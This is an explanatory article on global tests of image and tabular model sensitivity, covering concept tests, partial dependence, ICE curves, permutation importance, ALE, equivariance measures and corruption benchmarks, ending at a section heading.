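# Global tests of a model's sensitivity to chosen concepts and data transformations

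## What these tests ask of a model

A global sensitivity test measures how a trained machine-learning model's output changes when an analyst varies one property of the input. The property may be a column in a table, a rotation of an image, a texture such as stripes, or the gender of a person in a photograph. The analyst chooses the property beforehand and tests many inputs, so the result describes the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset. These tests belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people.

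*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the best-known tests of this kind. For an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories such as "zebra" or "fire engine", the test can check whether the score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

An image classifier that recognizes zebras may not rely on their stripes, though most people would guess that it does. Its developers gave it labelled photographs and a training procedure that adjusted its internal numbers until its answers mostly matched the labels. They did not specify that it should use stripes, and it could have matched the labels using the mane, the animal's outline or the dry grass in the background.

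### The parts of a classifier

A photograph reaches the classifier as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. This list is the input. A neural network passes it through a series of layers, each of which is a calculation that takes in numbers and outputs new ones. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain:

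H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The chain has no randomness, so the same photograph always yields the same activations and scores. If an analyst changes one thing and reruns the network, that change accounts for the whole difference in output.

The model produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities. Analysts often prefer the logit because the probability of "zebra" also depends on the scores of the other classes and barely changes once it is close to 0 or 1.

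The gradient lists, for each input number, the rate at which the logit changes when that number rises a little and the others stay fixed. Analysts can also compute the rate at which the "zebra" logit changes with each activation in any layer.

A linear classifier is a simple model that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Geometrically, it divides the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary, and its weights form an arrow perpendicular to that boundary. Researchers often train a linear classifier on the activations of a large network, for instance to find out whether the activations for striped and plain pictures fall on different sides of the boundary.

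### Why a heatmap does not settle it

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes it as giving each input feature (each pixel, in a photograph) a value for its influence on a class's logit. Many heatmaps are computed directly from the gradient.

A heatmap of a zebra photograph might highlight the animal's flank, which has stripes, fur, a curved edge and strong contrast between black and white. The map does not show which of these the model responded to. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) notes that such maps identify where the important features are but not what they represent.

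A heatmap covers only one image, so it doesn't directly show how important a concept is to a whole class. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs in which the ears are brighter in one heatmap than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", someone would have to look through the heatmaps one by one and form an impression. Averaging them pixel by pixel doesn't help, because the same pixel can fall on an ear in one photograph and on a sofa in another.

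The same researchers tested how well people form such impressions. They trained classifiers on pictures with captions written into them, then tested each classifier on pictures without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people recruited online looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study was small (two models, two kinds of heatmap, three classes), and the researchers were presenting a rival method. Even so, the participants had the easiest version of the task, because there were only two candidate cues and they were in different parts of the image, unlike stripes and fur, which appear in the same place.

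### Four steps and one formula

The alternative is to start from the property and test it directly. The tests differ a great deal in their machinery, but the analyst takes the same four steps in all of them:

1. Choose a factor, meaning the feature, concept or transformation to test.
2. Vary the exposure, meaning how much of the factor the model receives.
3. Record the change in the model's output.
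4. Aggregate the changes over many inputs.

Written as a formula, the basic quantity is an average difference:

effect = E[ f(x with more of the factor) − f(x with less of the factor) ]

The function f is the output under study, usually a logit, x is an input, and E is the average over all inputs in the chosen class or dataset. In an invented example, three zebra photographs have "zebra" logits of 9, 7 and 8, and painting out the stripes lowers these to 4, 6 and 2. The differences are 5, 1 and 6, and the effect is their average, 4.

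That average doesn't show that stripes hardly mattered in the second photograph. Averaging can also cancel out large effects. If a factor raises the logit by 3 for half of the inputs and lowers it by 3 for the other half, the average is zero, the same as if the factor had no effect. One remedy is to report the share of inputs for which the change is positive, as the TCAV score of Kim and colleagues does for small-step changes. But this share doesn't reflect the size of the changes, so a change of 0.01 counts as much as a change of 5.

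"More" can also be a very small amount. Move the input, or the activations, a short distance ε in a direction v that stands for the factor, divide the change in output by ε, and let ε shrink towards zero. What remains is a derivative:

lim (ε→0) [ f(x + εv) − f(x) ] / ε = ∇f(x) · v

The symbol ∇f(x) is the gradient, and the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results". Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, also treat gradient methods as perturbation methods whose perturbations are infinitesimal. The advantage is mostly practical, because once the analyst has the gradient for an input, testing another direction takes one dot product and doesn't require an altered photograph.

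A derivative, however, describes only the slope at the current input. Suppose a classifier's "zebra" logit rises as stripes appear and levels off once there are plenty of them. At an ordinary, fully striped zebra, the slope is zero, but painting out all the stripes makes the logit collapse. A small-step test and a large-step test would then give opposite results about whether the model is sensitive to stripes, even though both are calculated correctly. The tests measure different things, and an analyst has to decide which one the question was about.

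### Three ways to vary the exposure

The simplest option is to compare real inputs that have more of the factor with real inputs that have less. This requires only running the model and having labels that record which inputs are which. Yeh and colleagues note that labelling concept examples by hand is often impossible or too costly. A deeper problem is that real photographs rarely come in matched pairs, so the formula becomes a difference between two group averages, which also reflects anything else that distinguishes the groups.

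Editing or generating samples removes that problem if the procedure changes the factor and leaves everything else alone. A line or two of code can change a column in a table or rotate an image, but no such code exists for most concepts. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, consider the effect of the concept "male" on a classifier for "doctor". Ideally, one would replace each male doctor in the photographs with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. They approximate this with a generative model, which produces new images, and warn that it can introduce its own errors, such as drawing cars when instructed to draw a bicycle. Some edits have no clean version because two concepts exclude each other. Even if an edit removes only a zebra's stripes, the result is probably an animal that appeared in none of the training photographs,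 so the classifier's response may reflect the strangeness of the picture as much as the missing stripes.

The remaining option is to leave the photograph as it is and change the activations. The analyst runs the network up to some layer, changes the numbers there and lets the later layers finish the calculation. The change might be to set one unit to zero, copy in activations from another input, or add a direction that stands for "striped". This requires access to the model's internals, which rules out a commercial model that returns only its answers. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "portability" for whether an explanation method needs such access. The analyst still has to collect examples to establish which change in the activations amounts to more stripes, but the number can be small. For one class, Kim and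 colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

### Whole classes, and factors named in advance

Schwalbe and Finzel define a global explanation as one that explains the model and its logic as a whole, and a local explanation as one that explains an individual prediction. A heatmap is a local explanation. The tests described here are global in a more limited sense, because they cover one factor and one class or dataset at a time. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) rightly objects that the TCAV score is global only within each label and not over the whole dataset. For example, finding that stripes raise the "zebra" score in photographs of zebras does not show how stripes affect that score in photographs of deckchairs.

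The analyst also has to name the factor first, whereas other methods search for concepts automatically. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explain that supervised methods need labelled data for a concept that a person has specified, while unsupervised methods find concepts that matter to the model but that people may be unable to interpret. One technique that Yeh and colleagues review cuts images into segments and groups similar segments together. Another is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few patterns from a long list. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that these lists are not unique. The patterns on any one list are therefore only one possible description of what the model does.

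Choosing in advance what to test avoids having to interpret an unnamed pattern, and it lets a doctor or an auditor ask their own question. But the results are only as useful as the list of things tested. If the classifier relies on the dry grass and nobody thinks to test grass, the tests will miss the main cue even if they all run perfectly. The two approaches can be combined by using an automatic search to find a candidate concept and then a sensitivity test to measure its effect.

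### Encoded and used

A concept is encoded in a layer if it can be read from the layer's activations. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. A concept is used if changing it changes the model's output. Showing that a concept is encoded does not show that it is used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks internally, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

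Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a network whose activations contained information it no longer used. They trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps separate activations for each one, to count black shapes on a grid with 100% accuracy. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the activations of a patch containing a shape more than 90% of the time. When Huang and Chang replaced those activations with ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same.

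In the middle layers they found the reverse. The probes recovered the count poorly, yet swapping the activations of a single shape could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment used one network on an artificial task, with 20 pairs of images for the swaps, so it is weak evidence of how common such mismatches are, but it does show that a probe can err in both directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts a similar earlier result from language models. Researchers removed the information that a probe had found, measured the model's behaviour, and found that the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered for the task.

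### Association, intervention and confounding

The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses is a case of the more general gap between association and intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. Observation can establish whether A correlates with B, but a correlation alone does not show that changing A would change B. Showing that requires either actually changing A or making assumptions strong enough to stand in for the change.

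Goyal and colleagues give the clearest example of what goes wrong. In a collection of photographs, the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, as they might in pictures of city streets. A classifier trained on the collection has still learned to recognise bicycles from the bicycles themselves, so editing the cars out of the photographs hardly changes its "bicycle" score.

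Suppose an analyst compares real photographs with and without cars. Half of the photographs contain a car, half contain a bicycle, and the classifier outputs 1 if there is a bicycle and 0 otherwise. If the correlation between cars and bicycles is 0.8, then 90% of the photographs with cars also show a bicycle, against 10% of those without. The average output is therefore 0.9 with cars and 0.1 without. The analyst reports that cars raise the "bicycle" score by 0.8, but the true effect is zero because the classifier responds only to bicycles.

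This is confounding: a concept occurs together with another cause of the output, and the analyst credits it with the other's effect. Causal notation keeps the two quantities apart. The comparison of real samples estimates

E[ f(x) | car ] − E[ f(x) | no car ]

while the editing experiment estimates

E[ f(x) | do(car) ] − E[ f(x) | do(no car) ]

where "do" means that somebody put the car in or took it out, whatever else was in the picture. The second expression is what Goyal and colleagues call the causal concept effect. They add that global explanations are much more exposed to confounding than local ones. In a single photograph the pixels simply determine the output, whereas a summary over thousands of photographs takes in every habit of the places where people took them.

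Shifting activations is harder to classify. It intervenes on the network, since the later layers respond to the change, but whether it intervenes on the concept depends on the direction of the shift. If the analyst found the "car" direction by comparing street photographs with and without cars, that direction may point partly towards bicycles. Shifting activations along it would then raise a classifier's "bicycle" score even if that score doesn't depend on cars.

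## Varying one input feature across a dataset

The simplest factor to vary is a column in a table where each row describes one case and each column holds one named feature. An insurer's model might use a driver's age, years since getting a licence and car value to predict how many claims the driver will make in a year. To test the model's sensitivity to age, the analyst overwrites the age column and leaves the others unchanged.

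Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, does this for the whole dataset. The analyst sets age to 20 in every row, runs the model on all the rows and averages the predictions. They repeat this for 25, 30 and so on over a grid of values, and plot the averages against age. For a column j and a value v, the height of the curve is

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with column j set to v)

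where n is the number of rows and xᵢ is row i. The difference between the heights at 20 and at 60 is the average effect defined earlier, with the exposure going from one age to the other. If the feature's contribution simply adds to that of the other columns, so that f(x) = g(xⱼ) + h(other columns), the curve reproduces g apart from a vertical shift.

The curve describes the model, which may not match the world. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) note in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that the curve estimates the real effect of changing a feature only if the other columns meet the back-door criterion. Roughly, this means the other columns must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome.

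### When opposite slopes cancel

Suppose a model computes f = x₁x₂, where x₂ is −1 in half the rows and +1 in the other half, whatever the value of x₁. Setting x₁ to v in every row makes the prediction v in half the rows and −v in the rest. The average is zero for every v, so the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, even though moving x₁ from −1 to 1 changes every prediction by 2.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed skipping the average and drawing one curve per row. They call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. In the example, half of them rise with a slope of +1 and half fall with a slope of −1, and the dependence is obvious. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves, so drawing them takes no extra runs of the model. (Counting signs, as the TCAV score does, would give 50% here, which is no more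 informative than the flat line.)

The same thing happens with fitted models. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 rows in which the outcome fell by 5 for each unit increase in x₂ if a third feature was negative, and rose by 5 otherwise. They then trained a model on these rows using gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The partial dependence curve suggested that x₂ hardly mattered, but the ICE curves rose or fell steeply.

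Goldstein and colleagues also used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the median home price in each census tract of the Boston Housing data. The partial dependence curve for the age of a tract's homes was almost flat. To compare the individual curves, they shifted each one to start at zero. At the other end, the curves differed by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Greater age tended to raise the predicted price in tracts whose homes had more rooms than the median and lower it in the others. An analyst who saw only the average curve would have concluded that the model mostly ignored age.

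If a feature doesn't interact with the others, its ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height, so the plot can also be used to check whether their average is a fair summary. But in a big dataset, the curves overlap and hide the interesting ones, according to *VINE* (2019), which presents a tool for visualizing such interactions.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, reduces a feature to a single number. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each row receives some other row's value, and measures how much worse the predictions get:

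importanceⱼ = average loss with column j shuffled − average loss with the original data

The loss measures a prediction's error, for instance as the squared difference from the correct answer. Because the formula uses the loss, the analyst needs correct answers as well as inputs, and the result shows how much the model's accuracy depends on the column.

Opposite slopes don't cancel in this test. If x₁x₂ is also the correct answer in the example above, shuffling x₁ creates errors in both halves of the data, and these add up because squared errors are never negative. The importance of x₁ is twice its variance, the same as for the simpler model f = x₁. This value doesn't show that increasing x₁ raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half.

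### Rows that never occur

Partial dependence, ICE curves and permutation importance all put feature values into rows they didn't come from, and some of the resulting combinations are absurd. In the car insurance data that Xin and colleagues use, driver's age and licence age have a correlation of about 0.92, so setting driver's age to 20 in every row produces 20-year-olds who have held a licence for 40 years. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model with columns for gender and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

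The model still returns a prediction for such a row, but it had no training data nearby, so the prediction depends on how that type of model extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch argue that this is why permutation importance overrates correlated features, a pattern earlier researchers had noticed but not explained.

In Hooker and Mentch's simplest demonstration, the outcome equals x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ is irrelevant. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, so the training points lie along a diagonal band. They trained random forests on 200 such points and repeated this 100 times. Inside the band, the forests' predictions were approximately right and varied with x₁ alone. In the two empty corners, a decision tree can only predict an average of training points from one end of the band or the other, and x₂ partly determines which end. Shuffling moves many rows into those corners, so x₂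 appears to matter. A hundred neural networks trained on this kind of data failed differently, agreeing inside the band but disagreeing more and more outside it.

A larger simulation had ten features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them, with known weights. Features x₁ to x₅ all had a weight of 1, and x₉ had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks ranked those two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉ as well. Linear regression kept the right order, because a line fitted to a linear relationship remains correct where there is no data. The misranking therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which is a very common combination. Larger training sets corrected it when the correlation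 was weak but not when it was strong.

The forest in the first simulation does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so permutation importance measures a real property of the function. But it gives heavy weight to inputs that the model will rarely or never receive, which is the wrong weighting for an insurer's ordinary customers. The model's behaviour in the corners could still be worth knowing about if the model may later be used on a different population, or on people who are trying to confuse it.

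### Small steps between real rows

Impossible drivers can be avoided by using only real rows, so that the height of the curve at age 20 is the average prediction for drivers who are about 20. But this brings back the confounding seen with the cars and bicycles. Drivers of 20 also have new licences, so the curve for age mixes the effects of both columns.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley (2016) introduced in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, avoid both problems when the features' effects simply add up. The analyst divides the range of the feature into intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each. For every row in an interval, they run the model twice, with the feature at the interval's upper edge and at its lower edge, and take the difference. They average the differences within each interval and add up the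 averages from left to right:

ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ averageₖ[ f(xᵢ with column j at upper edge of k) − f(xᵢ with column j at lower edge of k) ] − constant

The sum runs over the intervals k up to the one containing v, the average is over the rows in interval k, and the constant centres the curve on zero. The method might change a 20-year-old driver's age to 19 or 21, but never to 60. For the function f = x₁ + x₂², each difference for x₁ compares two predictions with the same x₂, so x₂² cancels and the curve is the correct straight line.

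Apley tested this function with 200 rows in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal. He fitted a decision tree with 100 end points. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high around x₁ = 0.2 because part of the average came from a corner with no data, where the tree overestimated badly. The ALE curve stayed close to the truth. When he trained neural networks on 50 noisy versions of the data, ALE was close every time, while partial dependence was useless in many of the runs. Apley was presenting his own method, though, and both tests used a function in which the two features don't interact, the case ALE handles best. ALE also needs only two predictions per row, while partial dependence on a grid of 50 values needs 50. The method is still in use. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, applies ALE with 20 intervals to a model of survival times.

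Positive and negative effects can cancel out in ALE too. In the x₁x₂ example with x₂ equal to −1 or +1, half of the differences in every interval are positive and half are negative, so the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. Apley considers the same function with x₁ and x₂ drawn from bell curves with a positive correlation. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which tends to be negative where x₁ is negative and positive where x₁ is positive. Adding up these average slopes gives a U-shaped ALE curve, while the partial dependence curve is still flat. Apley doesn't think either curve is clearly more meaningful, and advises against interpreting single-feature curves alone when interactions are strong. Xin and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Grömping that partial dependence is conceptually sounder than ALE.

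Partial dependence measures the model's average prediction when every driver is given the same age, whereas ALE measures how the model responds to small changes in age among drivers who are already about that age. ALE then adds up these responses across ages, so the rise in its curve from age 20 to 60 combines responses from different drivers and may not match the response for any one of them.

### What a column adds to the others

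For importance scores, one remedy is conditional sampling. The analyst replaces a driver's age with a random age that is plausible given the rest of the row, so a driver with 40 years on the road might be assigned an age of 63 or 70. Another is to delete or shuffle the column, train a new model and compare its accuracy with the original's. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, these methods agreed. They also lowered the scores of x₁ and x₂ when the two were correlated, because each could partly stand in for the other.

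If a table contains the same column twice, conditional sampling and retraining will both give each copy a score of zero, even if the model relies heavily on both. Conditional sampling can't change one copy without contradicting the other, and a model retrained without one copy will do just as well with the copy that remains. So conditional sampling measures what a column contributes beyond the others. Retraining measures whether a learning procedure needs the column, and it does so partly by evaluating a model other than the one under study.

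The choice of test can change practical conclusions. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under the usual permutation test but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the forest, plausibly because other features carry much of the same information. The second result therefore doesn't show that the original forest is insensitive to temperature.

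Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a form of conditional sampling. They convert each column to a bell-curve scale, predict it from the other columns, shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, and convert the result back. They tested the method on the same ten-feature simulation, with 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. Hooker and Mentch judged the rankings by the known weights, under which x₁ and x₃ are equally important at any correlation, whereas Borgonovo and colleagues count only a feature's unique contribution. By that standard, x₁ and x₃ both score 0.167 when all features are independent, but when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, x₁ scores 0.033 and x₃ scores 0.176. The new method came close to these values for linear regression and neural networks but was more erratic for random forests. The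 same researchers also built an importance score from the small steps of ALE, but it still ranked the features wrongly.

On the Boston Housing data, impossible rows greatly distorted the results for a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features. The model explained about 92% of the variance in the test data, but shuffling the column for land zoned for large lots raised the model's error by about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so always guessing the average price would have been far more accurate than this model on the shuffled rows. With the restricted shuffle, the zoning column's importance fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the most important features. A second restricted method, which uses synthetic substitute columns called knockoffs, gave the zoning column an importance of 54. In theory the two methods should agree if the dependence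 between the columns has a particular bell-curve form, so the 75-fold gap suggests that at least one of them was still producing unrealistic rows. Impossible rows hardly affected the random forest here, although it had done badly in the simulations.

A developer can also mislead an auditor on purpose. Using insurance and criminal-justice data, Xin and colleagues showed that partial dependence plots can be made to look neutral while the model keeps nearly all of its discriminatory predictions. They recommend checking the correlations between columns first, then plotting every ICE curve along with the average, because plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles concealed much of the problem. They advise against ever using partial dependence plots to establish that a model treats people fairly.

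## Measuring the response to data transformations

An analyst can change a driver's age in an insurer's table by overwriting the value in the age column. The sharpness of a photograph depends on all the pixels together, so it can't be overwritten in the same way, but a short program can blur any picture by an exact rule. Similar programs can shift a picture three pixels to the left, rotate it by 10 degrees, add noise, lower the contrast or remove the colour.

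Write Tₜ for a transformation of strength t, so that T₁₀ might be a rotation by 10 degrees, while T₀ leaves the picture as it was. The response curve gives the average change in the output as the strength grows:

R(t) = E[ f(Tₜx) − f(x) ]

Rises and falls can cancel in this average, as they do in partial dependence. Researchers therefore often average the size of the change, count how often the predicted class changes, or plot accuracy against t. Some models output a list of numbers describing the picture instead of class scores. For these, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the lists from before and after the picture is transformed.

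Testing a single strength can be misleading. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gives accuracy at six strengths for a range of changes to photographs. It generates the changes with a model, so they are not exact, but the curves work in the same way. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-Large, a modern image classifier, fell from 93% on unaltered pictures to 92% at strength 1 and 80% at strength 2.5. A large version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, fell from 88% to 83% at strength 2.5. At strength 1, neither model seems to respond much and ConvNeXt is more accurate, but at 2.5, the highest strength, CLIP is more accurate.

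### Invariance and equivariance

A classifier that labels a photograph "cat" should usually give the same answer if the cat moves a little to the left. An output is invariant to a transformation if

f(Tₜx) = f(x)

for every input x and every strength t under consideration. Some outputs ought to change, though. If a model marks which pixels belong to the cat, the marks should move with the cat. Such an output is equivariant:

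f(Tₜx) = T′ₜ f(x)

T′ₜ is the matching change to the output, in this case the same shift applied to the marks. Invariance is the special case in which T′ₜ does nothing. Neither property is always desirable. For example, a model that classifies handwritten digits should not be invariant to turning a 6 upside down.

*What DINO saw* (2026) reports an equivariance test of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled pictures. The researchers transformed each picture, computed the model's activations, reversed the transformation on the activations and passed them to a linear classifier that labels each part of the picture. If DINOv2 were equivariant, the labels would be as accurate as without the transformation. The score, which is 1 when the predicted and true regions overlap perfectly, was 0.762 without a transformation. It was 0.760 after a shift that moved whatever left one edge to the opposite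 edge, but 0.476 after flipping the picture upside down and 0.456 after a quarter turn.

### The slope at zero

The small-step derivative from the first section has a counterpart here. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the response to an infinitesimal transformation:

Lf(x) = lim (t→0) [ T′₋ₜ f(Tₜx) − f(x) ] / t

Read from the inside out, the formula transforms the input slightly, runs the model, reverses the matching change in the output and compares the result with the original output. A class logit has no matching change to reverse, so its Lie derivative is the slope of f(Tₜx) at t = 0. This equals ∇f(x) · v, where v lists how fast each pixel value changes as the image starts to rotate. The direction v therefore differs between images.

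To summarize a model in one number, Gruver and colleagues square the Lie derivatives, so that opposite signs don't cancel, and average them over outputs and pictures:

local equivariance error = E[ ‖Lf(x)‖² ] / number of outputs

Gruver and colleagues computed this for 410 image classifiers. Many were convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so moving an object should shift the activations without otherwise changing them. Vision transformers have no such built-in rule, yet among models of similar accuracy, the two types showed no significant difference in equivariance. More accurate models tended to have smaller equivariance errors. Larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it.

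Because the Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, it can also be split by layer. Each layer's own error is multiplied by the amount that later layers amplify or shrink it, and the results add up to the network's total. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from layers that reduce the resolution and from the simple nonlinear functions between filters. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the new resolution shows up as a false coarse pattern, such as the moiré in a photo of a screen. When the picture shifts, the false pattern moves by the wrong amount. In one network, the layers' shares of the error were almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which supports this explanation.

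If the Lie derivative is zero for every input, the model is also equivariant to large transformations. Real models only come close to this, and only on the images tested. The equivariance error was larger on test photographs than on training photographs, and larger still on medical images unlike anything in the training data.

### Shifting by one pixel, rotating by thirty degrees

Tests with larger steps had already shown how fragile image classifiers could be. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. In one version, they cut two squares from each photograph, the second one pixel further along the diagonal than the first. In another, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one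 pixel. People can't see the difference between the two pictures in either case.

One copy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, changed its predicted class for 14% of the photographs in the cropping test and 29% in the black-background test. Another copy, from a different software library, had rates of 6% and 20%. The often-repeated figure of 30% therefore comes from pictures with unusual borders, while the cropping test, which imitates how such networks are trained, gave much lower rates. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern and which these results rule out, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns similar to those in the training data.

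Azulay and Weiss attribute this to subsampling. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre, and the next layer keeps only every second position. That layer then detects the eye at even positions and misses it at odd ones. One of the networks reduces the resolution by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance should hold for only one shift in 3,600. When they trained classifiers on the activations of intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predictions from early layers, and this share grew with depth.

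Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used larger changes, rotating each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about 10% of its width or height. They measured accuracy under a random transformation and under the worst of 775 combinations of rotation and shift for each picture.

| Test set | Unaltered | Random transformation | Worst of 775 |
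|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 94% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 93% | 61% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 31% |

Accuracy fell even when the whole picture stayed in the frame. Engstrom and colleagues trained a new ImageNet model on pictures with a black margin wide enough to keep every part visible, and its accuracy still fell from 74% to 15% in the worst case.

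They also trained an ImageNet model on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. Its accuracy was 66% on unaltered pictures and 69% on randomly transformed ones, so the transformations did not seem to hurt it on average. But its worst-case accuracy was 33%, hardly better than before. For many photographs some angle still produced a wrong answer, but the angle differed from photograph to photograph, so these errors didn't show in the average.

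Derivatives were little help in finding these failures. Engstrom and colleagues started from a random rotation and shift, then followed the gradient for 200 steps to increase the error. The standard ImageNet model's accuracy was then 63%, about the same as after a single random transformation, whereas taking the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 48%. The error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the slope at one angle is little use for predicting the error at another.

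Researchers have since made networks less sensitive to small shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a vision transformer designed to avoid aliasing. Under worst-case crops and shifts of fractions of a pixel, it was consistently more accurate than several other vision transformers of similar or larger size.

### Corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset that made such tests comparable between laboratories. It contains the ImageNet validation photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, brightness changes and compression, each at five strengths. Developers are supposed to test on these pictures without training on them.

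For each corruption c, the benchmark adds up the model's error rates E at the five strengths s and divides by the total for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

corruption errorᶜ = Σₛ E(model, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts the corruptions on a comparable scale, since fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 scored 76.7% against AlexNet's 100%, with 57% for brightness and 89% for blur resembling frosted glass. On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so ResNet-50's relative advantage was smaller on corrupted photographs.

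To measure only the deterioration, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error on undamaged pictures first:

relative corruption errorᶜ = Σₛ [ E(model, c, s) − E(model, clean) ] / Σₛ [ E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean) ]

By this measure, the networks from AlexNet to ResNet had hardly become more robust. The relative version is closer to the response curve because it starts from each model's own performance at strength zero. But both versions add up the results at the five strengths, so a model that deteriorates steadily can get the same score as one that suddenly fails at the highest strength.

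Their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of more than 30 slightly different pictures, such as a photograph sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. It doesn't require correct labels, so a model that predicts the same wrong class throughout each sequence gets a perfect score. ImageNet-C itself has no shifts, rotations or objects covering one another, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out.

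Researchers now apply the same formula to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses the least accurate model in each comparison as the reference instead of AlexNet. On MMBench, a fairly easy set of questions, the reference model answered 85.3% correctly when the images were undamaged. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest corruption errors, from 56% to 71% depending on the type of damage. On the harder MMMU-Pro, all models had corruption errors between 85% and 102%.

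These figures depend heavily on how accurate the models were before the damage. A model with 90% accuracy on MMBench would score 68% even if the damage affected neither it nor the reference, because its error rate is 10% and the reference's is 14.7%. On MMMU-Pro, the reference gets 69% of the undamaged questions wrong, which pulls the ratios towards 100%. The formula alone would produce much of the pattern that leads the paper to suggest that models differ less in robustness on hard questions.

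*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on images with 19 types of corruption at five strengths and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy. Some wrong answers became right, often unstably, while the probabilities behind other answers got worse. The researchers chose questions whose answers responded to corruption, so these effects are probably rarer in ordinary use. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in an earlier comparison of 84 CLIP models, sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the architecture of the image encoder.

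### Texture or shape

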